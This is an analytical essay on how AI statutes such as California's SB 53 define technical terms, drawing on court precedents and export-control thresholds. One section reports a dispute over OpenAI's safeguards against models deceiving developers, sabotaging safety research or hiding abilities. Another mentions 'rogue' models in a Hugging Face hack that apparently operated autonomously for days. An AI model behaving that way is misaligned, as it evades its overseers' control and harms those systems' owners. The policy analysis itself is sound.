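The Attorney General lost the proposed power to adjust SB 53's scope but can still sue for civil penalties. Deciding whom to sue requires interpreting the definitions, but that interpretation does not bind a court. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill let the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) adopt regulations designating federal laws, regulations or guidance that meet certain conditions. That power does not extend to deciding what a "critical safety incident" is.

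Developers can find guidance outside the government. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November report by Scott Singer and colleagues, is meant partly as a reference for people deciding the details of how to implement the law, such as how specific a framework should be and how to sort incident reports. The state can adopt the report's suggestions, but no company has to follow them.

California courts decide for themselves what a statute means. Under *Yamaha Corp. v. State Board of Equalization* (1998), they give an agency's reading more weight if the agency has relevant expertise, considered the question carefully and has been consistent. A court would probably give little weight to what Cal OES told legislators about the Hugging Face hack, since the office spoke before key evidence came out. A written policy adopted after public comment would carry more weight.

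### Federal agencies after *Loper Bright*

If Congress passes a frontier AI law, a federal agency will probably have to apply it, and courts now give agencies less room to interpret statutes than they did before 2024. Under *Chevron* deference, a federal court had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, even if the judges would have chosen another. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now find the best reading themselves, and an agency's view matters only as far as it persuades them.

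The Institute for Law and AI examined the consequences in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, written soon after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The paper's main example is a dispute over electric motors. A federal energy law lets the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for a "small electric motor", but the law's definition of the term does not resolve every case. In 2010 the department issued a regulation covering motors from 0.25 to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be "small". The court upheld the regulation because it found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable. Today, a court would choose whichever of the two definitions better fits the statute, unless it found that Congress had implicitly left the choice to the department.

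Suppose Congress adopted a threshold of 10^26 operations without specifying which operations count, and the Commerce Department issued a rule including those a model uses to write answers during reinforcement learning. Under *Chevron*, Halden would have had to show that the rule was unreasonable, which would have been very difficult. Now it would only have to persuade a court that another reading was better. The department might still win, but developers wouldn't know for sure until the court ruled.

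Congress can avoid most of this uncertainty by expressly telling an agency to define the term. The Institute thinks *Loper Bright* would probably not affect a statute modelled on President Biden's order, which directed the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions for reporting. In her dissent, Justice Elena Kagan warned that courts would now "play a commanding role" in deciding what rules constrain AI. The Institute considers this somewhat overstated because Congress can still delegate explicitly.

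Explicit delegation is difficult because Congress has to guess which part of a definition will become unclear. A version of SB 1047 from May 2024 would have covered models likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. If a federal statute used that test, an agency might want to publish the equivalent compute figure each year. A company could challenge that figure if the agency lacked express authority to set it. If the agency had authority to set only compute figures, it might be unable to respond to a breakthrough that made some other measure more relevant. The pending FRONTIER Act has this limitation. It clearly lets an official raise the compute threshold, but it doesn't obviously let the official decide which operations count.

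A very broad delegation creates other legal risks. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, so a statute that delegates rulemaking must include an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. This test is usually easy to meet, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both in 1935. Under the newer "major questions" doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. A statute that tells an agency to define "frontier model" to cover models that pose catastrophic risk, and lists factors to consider, would probably carry less legal risk than one that lets the agency regulate whatever AI it considers dangerous.

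### Should a statute or an agency define the term?

The Institute sees advantages in both agency and statutory definitions. Agencies can draw on technical expertise, write more detailed definitions than Congress and revise them without new legislation. A statutory definition has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to overturn. A company can challenge a regulation by arguing that the agency exceeded its authority or skipped a required procedure, but these arguments don't work against a statute. A statute can also set a general definition and let an agency fill in the details, which can clarify the general definition but normally cannot override it.

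Agencies can be slow too. They usually have to publish a proposal, invite comments, respond to them and then wait at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. This takes several months to several years, and White House review of economically significant rules typically adds several months. An agency can skip steps for "good cause", as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the waiting period for a rule on selling AI chips to China. Congress can also shorten the procedure by statute. That seems worth doing for a definition tied to a fast-moving technology, although public comments also help an agency find mistakes, such as a draft that wrongly covers weather models.

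### When a company's own wording becomes enforceable

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to follow its own published safety framework but does not prescribe the framework's thresholds or safeguards, so much of what the company must do depends on how its own staff worded the framework. A dispute over a sentence in one such framework began about five weeks after the law took effect.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in early February 2026. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which sorts models by how dangerous their abilities are. A High model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. GPT-5.3-Codex passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests. In one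 of them, a set of simulated networks, it completed 12 of 15 attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI did not consider these results proof that the model was High, but it could not rule that out, so it treated the model as High as a precaution.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The framework required special safeguards meant to stop High models from deceiving their developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before it deployed the model.

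OpenAI replied that the framework did not require the safeguards. In a note in the system card, it said it had "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous and could suggest that any internal deployment of a model rated High in cybersecurity needed them. It said it had meant to require them only when high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, and promised to make the framework more explicit.

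OpenAI's reading makes sense because a model that is good at hacking but loses track of its plan after an hour is less likely to escape or sabotage research than one that can keep going for days. But the published words may not have allowed that reading. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode, wrote that after reading the relevant documents, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

OpenAI's defence also depended on the model lacking long-range autonomy, which OpenAI could not measure well. It acknowledged that it had no robust tests for this and relied on substitutes, backed by its own experts' judgment. According to the same document, US government testers saw the model still finding new results after tens of hours of work on hacking tasks. That doesn't prove long-range autonomy in OpenAI's sense, but it makes the company's confidence harder to justify. OpenAI was also less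 cautious here than it had been about hacking. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability, but it treated the lack of evidence of autonomy as a reason not to apply the safeguards.

OpenAI had been monitoring its internal models for five months and thought the results suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex had little tendency to misbehave. But it monitored them after the fact, and conceded that this did not prevent harm well enough to meet the framework's standard for internal deployment.

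No official ruling on the February dispute has become public. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. If the office sued, a court would have to interpret an ambiguous framework, and SB 53 contains no rule for that. In contract cases, courts often read an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it. A framework is not a contract, but the reason behind the rule applies fairly well, because OpenAI could have written the sentence more clearly. Courts are reluctant to penalise people under unclear rules, but a company has a weak argument that it was surprised by wording it wrote itself.

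Good faith might help OpenAI with only part of such a case. According to the Assembly committee, SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. This could protect OpenAI's public claim that it had complied. The committee describes no similar exception to the separate duty to comply with the framework, so an honest misreading could still be a violation.

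A company can change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI could therefore have lawfully added the autonomy condition before the release. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 basically requires companies to adopt a safety plan of their choice and not violate it, but lets them change it as needed. If the condition was already part of the framework, the note in the system card only explained it, but if the condition was new, a note outside the framework was probably not enough.

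This arrangement can reward vague writing. A company that promises "appropriate" safeguards can hardly ever break its promise, while one that names a threshold and the measures it triggers gives the Attorney General something to enforce. The legislature could reduce this problem by requiring companies to resolve known ambiguities before deploying a model. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have done so even without such a requirement.

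The wording came up again after the Hugging Face hack in July. Nolan (2026) noted in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models...* that the models involved reportedly operated on their own for days. OpenAI had already rated one of them, GPT-5.6, as High in cybersecurity. If working alone for days counts as long-range autonomy, the safeguards were required even under OpenAI's February reading.

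Experts also asked whether the models had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. One part of the Critical definition requires a model to find unknown security flaws "of all severity levels". Johnston thought the models had clearly reached the level, but acknowledged that OpenAI might dispute this because nobody outside the company knew whether the flaws the models used were severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about this. The article calls the framework a voluntary commitment, but although OpenAI chose its contents, it has a duty to follow it.

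### Can a definition be too vague to enforce?

A company can also ask a court to strike down a law because one of its terms is unclear. Under the US Constitution's guarantee of due process, a law is void for vagueness if it fails to give an ordinary person fair notice of what it prohibits or requires, or if it has so few standards that it invites seriously discriminatory enforcement. The Supreme Court stated this test in *United States v. Williams* (2008).

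Under the same judgment, a law is vague if nobody can tell which fact has to be proved, not merely because that fact will sometimes be hard to prove. In *Coates v. Cincinnati* (1971), the court struck down a ban on gathering on a pavement in a way "annoying" to passers-by, because people find different things annoying and the city had specified no standard. Courts are more tolerant of vagueness in economic regulation than in laws that restrict speech or carry criminal penalties, because businesses can be expected to consult the rules before they act and can often ask the regulator for clarification.

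xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made a vagueness argument against AB 2013, the California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. It sued Attorney General Rob Bonta on 29 December 2025, three days before the first summaries were due. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), it asked the court to block enforcement while the case continued. It also argued that the law took its trade secrets without compensation and forced it to speak, contrary to the First Amendment.

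Judge Jesus Bernal denied the request on 4 March 2026. The table lists xAI's objections with the judge's answers, which come from extracts of the order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026).

| xAI's objection | Judge Bernal's answer |
|---|---|
| A "high-level summary" could be 100 words or 100 pages | A precise list of twelve topics follows the phrase |
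| The law does not define "dataset" or "data point" | xAI uses "dataset" with ease in its own complaint and has not alleged that the industry finds the term ambiguous |
| The list of topics is not complete, so a company cannot know what else to include | A law can be clear enough with no list of factors, so an incomplete list is probably enough |
| The law refers both to data used to "train" a model and to data used in its "development" | The court needs evidence about what the legislature intended and how the industry uses the words |
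| The law may cover systems that a developer licenses or adapts from others | xAI has not alleged that it has any such systems |

The answer about "dataset" is weaker than the others, because people can use a word without knowing where its boundary lies. xAI asked whether each website it collects is a separate dataset or the whole public internet is one. But AB 2013 lets developers give the number of data points in general ranges, so the difference may not matter much. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI had already published their summaries. That is some evidence that a developer can work out what to do, though it doesn't show that both companies read the terms correctly.

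The objection about "training" and "development" is more serious, because a company may collect a lot of data that it never uses to train the finished model. But a court would normally choose between the two meanings rather than strike down the law. The last row shows why companies often cannot get an answer in advance. Judge Bernal treated the case as a challenge to how the law applies to xAI, although the motion also attacked it as vague for everyone. Under that approach, a court will not resolve a problem until xAI actually faces it.

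The order is not a final ruling on vagueness. To win a preliminary injunction, xAI had to show that it was likely to succeed, and the judge left open that later evidence might lead to a different result. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, where CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* lists the case as No. 26-1591. The company asked the court on 18 November to reverse the refusal. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

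A vagueness challenge to most of SB 53's definitions would probably fail. The threshold of 10^26 operations is a definite number, though it may be very hard for an outsider to check whether a model meets it. The statute could be read to include or exclude the answers from reinforcement learning, and a court can choose between those readings. The word "extensively" in the provision on internal use is imprecise, but a company can avoid the problem by doing the review early.

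"Materially increased catastrophic risk" is the phrase most open to challenge, because SB 53 does not specify what the risk must have increased from. A developer could argue that this makes it unclear which facts it has to report. California could answer that a court should first look for a reasonable meaning, such as an increase over the risk in the developer's latest assessment, and that large AI companies have lawyers and risk experts who can apply it. The state would probably win, especially since the law's penalties are civil. But the court might still refuse to fine the first company that read the phrase differently.

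xAI's free-speech argument threatens SB 53 more than its vagueness and trade-secret arguments do. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a ruling on vagueness or trade secrets could invalidate AB 2013 but would probably matter less for other laws, because it would depend on AB 2013's wording and the information it demands. A broad First Amendment ruling could affect almost any compulsory disclosure, including the reports that California, New York and Illinois require from frontier developers. Judge Bernal applied an intermediate test, which requires the state to show that the disclosure directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win under that test. xAI wants the strictest test, which few laws survive, and clearer definitions would do little to help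 SB 53 pass it.

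## What happened when earlier laws fixed technical terms?

No court has yet interpreted California's threshold of 10^26 operations, which took effect in January 2026. But American laws on telephones, computer crime, internet service and exports have relied on technical definitions for decades, and judges and officials have had to apply them to technology the drafters had never seen.

### Autodialers

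In the early 1990s telemarketers used machines that generated telephone numbers, at random or in sequence, and then dialled them. Random dialling could reach emergency services, and sequential dialling could block every line at a business with consecutive numbers. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 therefore restricted calls from an "automatic telephone dialing system" to emergency lines, hospital rooms and mobile phones. Congress defined this system as equipment with the capacity to "store or produce telephone numbers to be called" and to dial them. The part about storing or producing numbers ends with a comma and the words "using a random or sequential number generator".

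In 2014 Facebook sent Noah Duguid several text messages warning that someone had tried to log in to an account. Duguid had never had a Facebook account, though a previous owner of the number may have had one. Unable to stop the messages, Duguid sued. Facebook's system sent the messages automatically to numbers it had stored but did not generate any numbers.

The case depended on which verbs the words after the comma modify. Duguid argued that they modify only "produce", which would make any equipment that stores and dials numbers an autodialer. Facebook argued that they also modify "store", which would exclude any equipment without a number generator.

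The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Facebook in *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021). Justice Sonia Sotomayor's opinion for the court relied mainly on the series-qualifier canon, under which a modifier at the end of a list of parallel verbs normally applies to all of them. For example, a rule that students must not "complete or check" graded homework, using homework-help websites, does not ban completing homework altogether. The two verbs in the Act also share an object, "telephone numbers to be called", and the comma suggests that the modifier applies to the whole clause. Duguid invoked a rival rule, under which a modifier applies only to what comes immediately before it, but in the Act that is "telephone numbers to be called", not "produce".

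Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result but thought the court relied too heavily on the canon. He wrote that the homework example works because everyone knows that teachers want students to do their homework. "On Saturday, he relaxes and exercises vigorously" also ends with a modifier, but readers apply it only to "exercises."

Ordinary usage gave Duguid some support, since people don't normally talk about storing a number with a generator. Sotomayor answered that patents from as early as 1988 described devices that stored numbers this way. She also thought Duguid's reading produced a stranger result, because almost every modern mobile phone can store and dial numbers, so an ordinary owner could have risked a $500 penalty for an automatic text reply.

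Duguid also argued that number generators were a "senescent technology" and that a law limited to them would allow huge numbers of robocalls. The court replied that his disagreement was with Congress, which had chosen a narrow definition. It added that a separate part of the Act still banned many calls with an artificial or recorded voice, whatever equipment made them.

Anyone who asked a court to apply SB 53 to a dangerous model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations would probably get the same reply. Their argument would be weaker than Duguid's, because the statute's threshold of 10^26 operations can be read only one way.

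SB 53's rule on *counting* operations, by contrast, contains a sentence much like the one in Duguid's case. The sentence lists fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other material modifications", and ends with the words "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Suppose one company trains a model with 9.2 × 10^25 operations, a second company fine-tunes it with 7 × 10^24, and Halden, the invented company, fine-tunes it further with 5 × 10^24. If the closing words apply to the whole list, only Halden's fine-tuning is added to the original run, and the total is 9.7 × 10^25. If they apply only to "other material modifications", the second company's fine-tuning counts too, and the total is 1.04 × 10^26.

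The series-qualifier canon favours the first reading, under which SB 53 would not cover the model. But SB 53 has no comma before the closing words, and California's courts can follow their own rules of interpretation.

A narrow definition would do more harm to SB 53 than to the telephone law, because nearly everything in SB 53 depends on the definition of a frontier model, while the telephone law's ban on recorded voices did not depend on the definition of an autodialer. However, California's Department of Technology has to review the frontier model definition every year, so the legislature should at least find out when it is out of date.

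### Access to a computer

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation, or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". The second phrase means using permitted access to obtain information "that the accesser is not entitled so to obtain".

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had a valid login for a police database. As part of an FBI sting, an acquaintance offered him about $5,000 to look up a licence plate, and he did. The search broke a department rule against personal use of the database. A jury convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and the trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

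The main dispute in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) was over the word "so" in the definition. The government argued that it referred to all the circumstances in which someone obtained the information, including a forbidden purpose. Van Buren argued that it referred only to the method already mentioned in the definition, using a computer one is allowed to access. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion adopted Van Buren's reading. Under this "gates-up-or-down" approach, a person either can or cannot enter a particular part of a computer system, and the reason for entering doesn't matter. Van Buren was allowed into the database, so his conviction could not stand.

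The government argued that any ordinary speaker of English would say Van Buren had exceeded authorised access. Barrett answered that a court must follow a statute's explicit definition even when it departs from ordinary meaning. Congress had also removed a reference to the user's purposes that appeared in a 1984 version of the law, which weakened the government's case.

Barrett then noted that many employers allow only business use of their computers, so under the government's reading an employee who read the news at work would be a criminal. So might someone who broke a website's terms by embellishing a dating profile. The provision had originally protected only certain financial information, but by 2021 it covered every computer connected to the internet, so an unclear phrase could do far more harm. The government cited its charging policy, but had written there only that charges "may not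 be warranted" in such cases.

Barrett called these consequences "extra icing on a cake already frosted", because the text had already settled the case. A company resisting a broad reading of "frontier developer" in SB 53 should likewise argue from the text first and the consequences second. Under the broad reading, a hotel company could owe a catastrophic-risk framework because it had spent $11,000 fine-tuning someone else's model. That argument is effective, and will become more so as more downloadable models exceed 10^26 operations. But it would probably only reinforce the better argument that the hotel company itself has not "used" that much computing power.

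The ruling also supports taking SB 53's unusual definitions literally. An engineer would say that Halden had deployed an agent if every employee used it, but SB 53's definition requires that a third party have access, and a court following *Van Buren* would apply that definition. Such a court would also be more willing than the Getty judge to let a definition override a word's ordinary meaning, so it might accept that a "model" is a whole "system".

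The argument from breadth will be weaker in most AI cases. Ordinary people risked prison under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, while large companies face civil penalties under SB 53. Barrett also found it implausible that a crime would depend on how an employer had worded its computer policy, as it would have under the government's reading. That objection doesn't apply to SB 53, because the legislature deliberately made a developer's duties depend on the wording of the developer's own framework.

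The definition OpenAI proposed after the Hugging Face hack resembles the gate test because it depends on whether conduct could "bypass" another party's security controls. The gate was up at the German wiki, but the test is harder to apply to a website whose terms forbid automated visitors but which does nothing to keep them out. The Supreme Court did not decide whether a gate has to be a technical barrier, according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*, though a Lawfare analysis points to a footnote suggesting that the test might rest on authentication, such as a password. California's legislature could avoid that dispute by stating whether written terms count as security controls.

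### Internet service

US communications law distinguishes two kinds of service. A "telecommunications service" carries information of the user's choosing between points the user specifies, without changing it, as telephone service does. An "information service" offers the ability to store, process or retrieve information, among other things. Companies that offer telecommunications services are common carriers, which must charge reasonable rates, avoid discrimination and let other networks connect to theirs, while companies that offer only information services have none of these duties.

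Congress adopted the definitions in 1996, based on rules the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had written in 1980. They fit dial-up internet fairly well. A customer's computer called an internet provider over a telephone line, so the telephone company supplied the transmission and the provider, usually a separate business, supplied the internet access. Cable companies then began selling both together over their own lines.

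In 2002 the FCC decided that cable internet was only an information service, and the Supreme Court upheld this in *National Cable & Telecommunications Association v. Brand X Internet Services* (2005). Cable companies used telecommunications, but the Court had to decide whether they "offered" it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Says Broadband Cable Lines Need Not Be Shared* (2005) explains that the majority compared the service to a car, whose parts work together as one product, rather than to a pet sold with a leash. According to the Quello Center, Justice Antonin Scalia's dissent compared the majority's view to a pizzeria's claim that it delivers pizza but doesn't offer delivery.

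Both comparisons are reasonable, which fits the majority's finding that "offer" was ambiguous. The majority left the choice to the FCC instead of to "warring analogies", a phrase that *Defining Cable Broadband Internet Access Service* (Welborn and Goldfarb, 2005) quotes from the opinion. Under the *Chevron* rule of the time, the FCC could also change its interpretation if it explained why, and it did so repeatedly.

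| FCC decision | Broadband classified as | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 (cable only) | Information service | Supreme Court upheld it in 2005 |
| 2015 | Telecommunications service | D.C. Circuit upheld it |
| 2017 | Information service | D.C. Circuit upheld it |
| 2024 | Telecommunications service | Sixth Circuit set it aside in 2025 |

The presidency changed parties before each reversal, but Congress did not change the definitions. The dispute mattered because the FCC could impose net neutrality rules, which stop internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites, only if broadband was a telecommunications service.

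The Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in June 2024, two months after the FCC's last reversal, so the Sixth Circuit decided for itself how best to read the statute in *In re MCP No. 185* (2025). The court held that *Brand X* did not bind it, because that decision had approved only the FCC's 2002 order. It then relied on the phrase "offering of a capability". It reasoned that a broadband company offers an information service because it gives customers the capability to retrieve films from Netflix's servers, even though it doesn't make the films.

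The FCC objected that, on the judges' reading, a telephone company would also offer an information service, since a caller gets information from a friend. The judges replied that callers create their words as they talk, while "information" in the statute means information that already exists in some recorded form. That distinction keeps telephone service outside their definition, but it isn't entirely satisfactory, because broadband also carries live conversations.

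Even this ruling may not be final. The groups that had defended the FCC's rules in court announced in August 2025 that they would not ask the Supreme Court to review it (Free Press' *Public-Interest Groups Decline to Seek Supreme Court Review* (2025)). But one of them, the Benton Institute, said that it expects to bring a later case and that the ruling conflicts with two other appeal courts (Broadband Breakfast's *Public Interest Groups Won’t Take Net Neutrality Case to Supreme Court Now* (2025)). California, Washington and New York also have their own net neutrality rules. The Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) considers it unlikely that the FCC could override them, because federal appeal courts have said it cannot displace state rules where it has no power to regulate.

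The dispute over "offer" could easily recur with AI, because companies build models into finished products much as cable companies built transmission into internet access. Suppose Halden sells a tax-advice app with its frontier model inside. Customers type in their income and receive a completed form. Halden might argue that it offers tax advice and has not made a frontier model available to anyone, so it owes no transparency report under SB 53.

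In *Brand X*, opponents warned that any carrier could escape regulation by bundling its service with something else, and the FCC answered that only inseparable components were exempt. Halden's model is hard to separate from its app, but its argument for exemption is weaker under SB 53 than it would have been under the 1996 Act, because SB 53 covers making a model available "for use" and defines a model as a system. Recital 97 of the EU's AI Act treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and releases that system.

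California is unlikely to see reversals like the FCC's, because no California agency can issue binding, industry-wide rules on SB 53's definitions as the FCC could in its own field. The FRONTIER Act would create a different problem by letting an administration raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If one administration raised it to 10^28, the next would need Congress to bring it back down.

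### Export limits for computers

Export controls are the closest precedent for a compute threshold, because they also use a number as a proxy for danger. For more than a decade, the United States measured a computer's power in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters needed a licence to send certain countries any machine that scored above a set limit. An Intel 386, a common processor in personal computers of the late 1980s, scored about 6 MTOPS.

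| Date | Limit in MTOPS | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| Until 1998 | 260 | General national-security control |
| From 1998 | 2,000 | General national-security control |
| October 2000 | 28,000 | Licence-free exports to "tier 3" countries, including China and Russia |
| Until January 2002 | 85,000 | The same |
| Announced January 2002 | 190,000 | The same |

The limit for tier 3 countries rose almost sevenfold in about fifteen months. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) attributes the October 2000 change to continuing technological advances in the computer industry.

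Officials found it hard to keep every figure up to date. In *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the Bureau of Industry and Security conceded that one provision on handling licence applications still contained a limit of 500 MTOPS, which it had "repeatedly overlooked" while raising the main limit. AI thresholds could also become outdated, because New York and Illinois copied California's figure into their own statutes, which would not change automatically if California changed its own.

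Raising the limit also did not change what was measured. Congress's auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office, explained in *Export Controls* (2000) that the system was ineffective because it controlled individual machines. A country could buy many uncontrolled computers and link them into a cluster more powerful than any computer it could import. SB 53 has a comparable weakness because it counts operations one model at a time. A developer could run hundreds of agents built on several smaller models, and none of the models would count as a frontier model, however capable the agents were together.

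The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the successor to the export agency, also found that the formula could overstate an ordinary computer's scientific ability by a factor of two, because it counted simple operations on short numbers, which cheap processors could by then do in bulk for video and sound. The formula arguably understated the ability of the specialised "vector" supercomputers that mattered more to national security.

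In April 2006 BIS replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance", measured in weighted teraflops. The measure includes only high-precision arithmetic, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by 0.9 for vector processors and by 0.3 for others. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, so a vector machine reached it at about 0.83 trillion operations per second and an ordinary cluster at 2.5 trillion. BIS described the 0.3 weight as a rough approximation. It had considered counting processors, or including the speed of memory and internal connections, but concluded that these alternatives would raise problems of definition or require more confidential data from manufacturers.

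Even with the new measure in place, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) raised the limit again, following an agreement among the countries that coordinate these controls.

EU and American AI laws count every operation equally, whatever its precision, an approach that BIS abandoned in 2006. If developers move to less precise arithmetic and do more of it, their totals will rise faster than their models' abilities, and a threshold will cover more models than its drafters intended. Weighting operations by precision would correct for this, but it would make the total harder to calculate and give companies another thing to dispute.

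Export-control limits could be changed faster than California's threshold, however. The participating countries agreed on the new measure in December 2005, the President sent Congress the required report on 3 February 2006, and the rule took effect on 24 April. A new threshold in California would normally take about a year. But the justifications for these faster changes drew criticism. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) called for more thorough analysis to support the increase to 190,000 MTOPS, and GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the reasons given for the new limit did not fully meet the requirements Congress set in a November 1997 law.

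### Chips made to fall below the line

In October 2022 BIS restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. According to GAO, BIS has reported that China could use advanced semiconductors to modernise its military, develop nuclear weapons and conduct espionage. A chip needed a licence if it met two conditions:

- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.
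- Its processing score was at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.

Nvidia's A100 did 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scored 4,992. The newer H100 did 989 trillion and scored about 15,800. Both met the first condition too.

The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid it by selling a chip that failed either one. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and later the H800, versions of the same two chips with the data rate cut to 400 gigabytes per second. The slower connection made the H800 less convenient for training very large models, which requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, but the chip still scored more than three times the processing limit.

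BIS rewrote the rule in October 2023. It dropped the condition on data rates, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to require a licence. It also added a test for smaller chips, because a buyer could otherwise combine several that each scored below the limit. A chip scoring at least 1,600 needed a licence if its density, meaning its score divided by its area in square millimetres, was 5.92 or more. For example, a chip with a score of 1,600 and an area of 250 square millimetres has a density of 6.4, and three of them together match the 4,800 limit. Lighter restrictions began at a score of 2,400 for many less dense chips, and Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368.

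AI statutes that apply only when two conditions are both met encourage the same response. SB 1047 and New York's original RAISE Act paired a compute test with a cost test, and the FRONTIER Act pairs revenue with spending. SB 53's single compute test for a frontier model is harder to avoid this way, although a company can still plan a training run that stops at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold.

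Companies are more likely to stay just below a legal threshold when they gain more by doing so. Nvidia stood to lose sales worth billions of dollars. A developer that stays just below California's threshold of 10^26 operations avoids some documents and incident reports, but gives up computing power that would have improved its model. At present, most serious developers would probably rather have the better model. They will have more reason to stay below the threshold if California adopts the mandatory standards and emergency shutdown power recommended in Governor Newsom's November announcement.

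A chip is also easier to check than a model. BIS can buy an H20 and measure how fast it runs, but nobody can tell from a finished set of weights how many operations produced them. And BIS closed the gap in its own rule within about a year, without asking Congress. The European Commission could similarly amend the AI Act's thresholds, but no California agency could amend SB 53's.
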